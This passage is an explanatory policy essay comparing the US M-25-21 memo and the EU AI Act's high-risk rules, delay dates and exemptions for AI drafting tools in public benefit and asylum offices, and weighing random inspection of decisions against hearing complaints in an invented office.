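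The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the main date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include the office's monitoring duty and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The rights to complain and to receive an explanation are in chapter IX, so they appear to have kept the August 2026 date. But an applicant can claim an explanation only if the system is high-risk, which may be hard to show before the classification rules apply.

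The Act covers drafting tools in some offices but not in others. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to evaluate eligibility for public benefits, help examine asylum applications, or help judges research and apply the law, but not systems for writing regulations or ministerial memos. Article 6 also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for instance, it only improves work a human has completed or performs a preparatory task. A tool that polishes a finished decision is probably exempt. A tool that summarizes asylum interviews could change the outcome by leaving out the searches of a brother's house, so an office should not assume that it is exempt as preparatory.

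| | M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Continuing monitoring, with human review where feasible | Monitoring by the office and the supplier |
| Complaints | Human review and appeal of the decision, when appropriate | Complaint to a regulator about the system; explanation of the decision |
| Main date | April 2026 | 2 December 2027 for the office's duties; apparently 2 August 2026 for complaints and explanations |
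| When drafting counts | The draft is a principal basis for the decision | The tool has a listed purpose and no exemption applies |

Neither set of rules requires anyone to sample decisions at random or to compare the errors that inspectors find with the complaints that people make. An agency could comply with M-25-21 by having one team monitor the tool and another hear appeals, even if the two teams never spoke.

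### The case against combining them

Inspection uses staff who could be handling complaints. In the invented office with ten times the volume, the responder can hear only 400 of 4,000 complaints. If each takes two hours, the 667 hours spent on inspection would be enough to hear another 333. At the usual success rate, those would correct about 125 decisions, compared with the 70 that inspection corrects. That backlog is a good argument for cutting the inspection sample to perhaps 300 files, which would take 100 hours and still measure how often inspectors find errors to within about two percentage points. But if the office cut the sample to zero, it could not detect errors in recipients' favour or tell whether a new version of the tool was worse.

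Searches can also delay decisions. South Africa aims to seek public comment again on its withdrawn AI policy nine months after the first draft, and an expert panel will authenticate every reference before then, according to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset*. Most of that time is for other work, since one person spending an hour on each of the 67 references could finish in two weeks. The panel is also reviewing the policy's substance, and the Cabinet has to approve a new draft. A benefit office can avoid most of this delay by continuing to decide and pay claims while it searches, holding back only letters that share the suspected fault.

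The most serious danger is that good inspection results make an office dismissive of complaints. An appeals officer who knows that 95% of decisions are correct may assume that the tenant in front of her is probably wrong. In the invented office that assumption would be mistaken, because 250 of the 400 people who complain are right. The 95% describes all decisions, but people who complain have usually noticed something that seems wrong. The inspection figures may also overstate accuracy, as they did at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

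An office can reduce this risk by keeping its overall accuracy rate out of individual appeals and publishing error rates for particular groups of cases. If inspectors find that the tool miscalculates income for one in five seasonal workers, a seasonal worker could cite that figure in her appeal, giving the officer a reason to recalculate her income before deciding whether to believe her.
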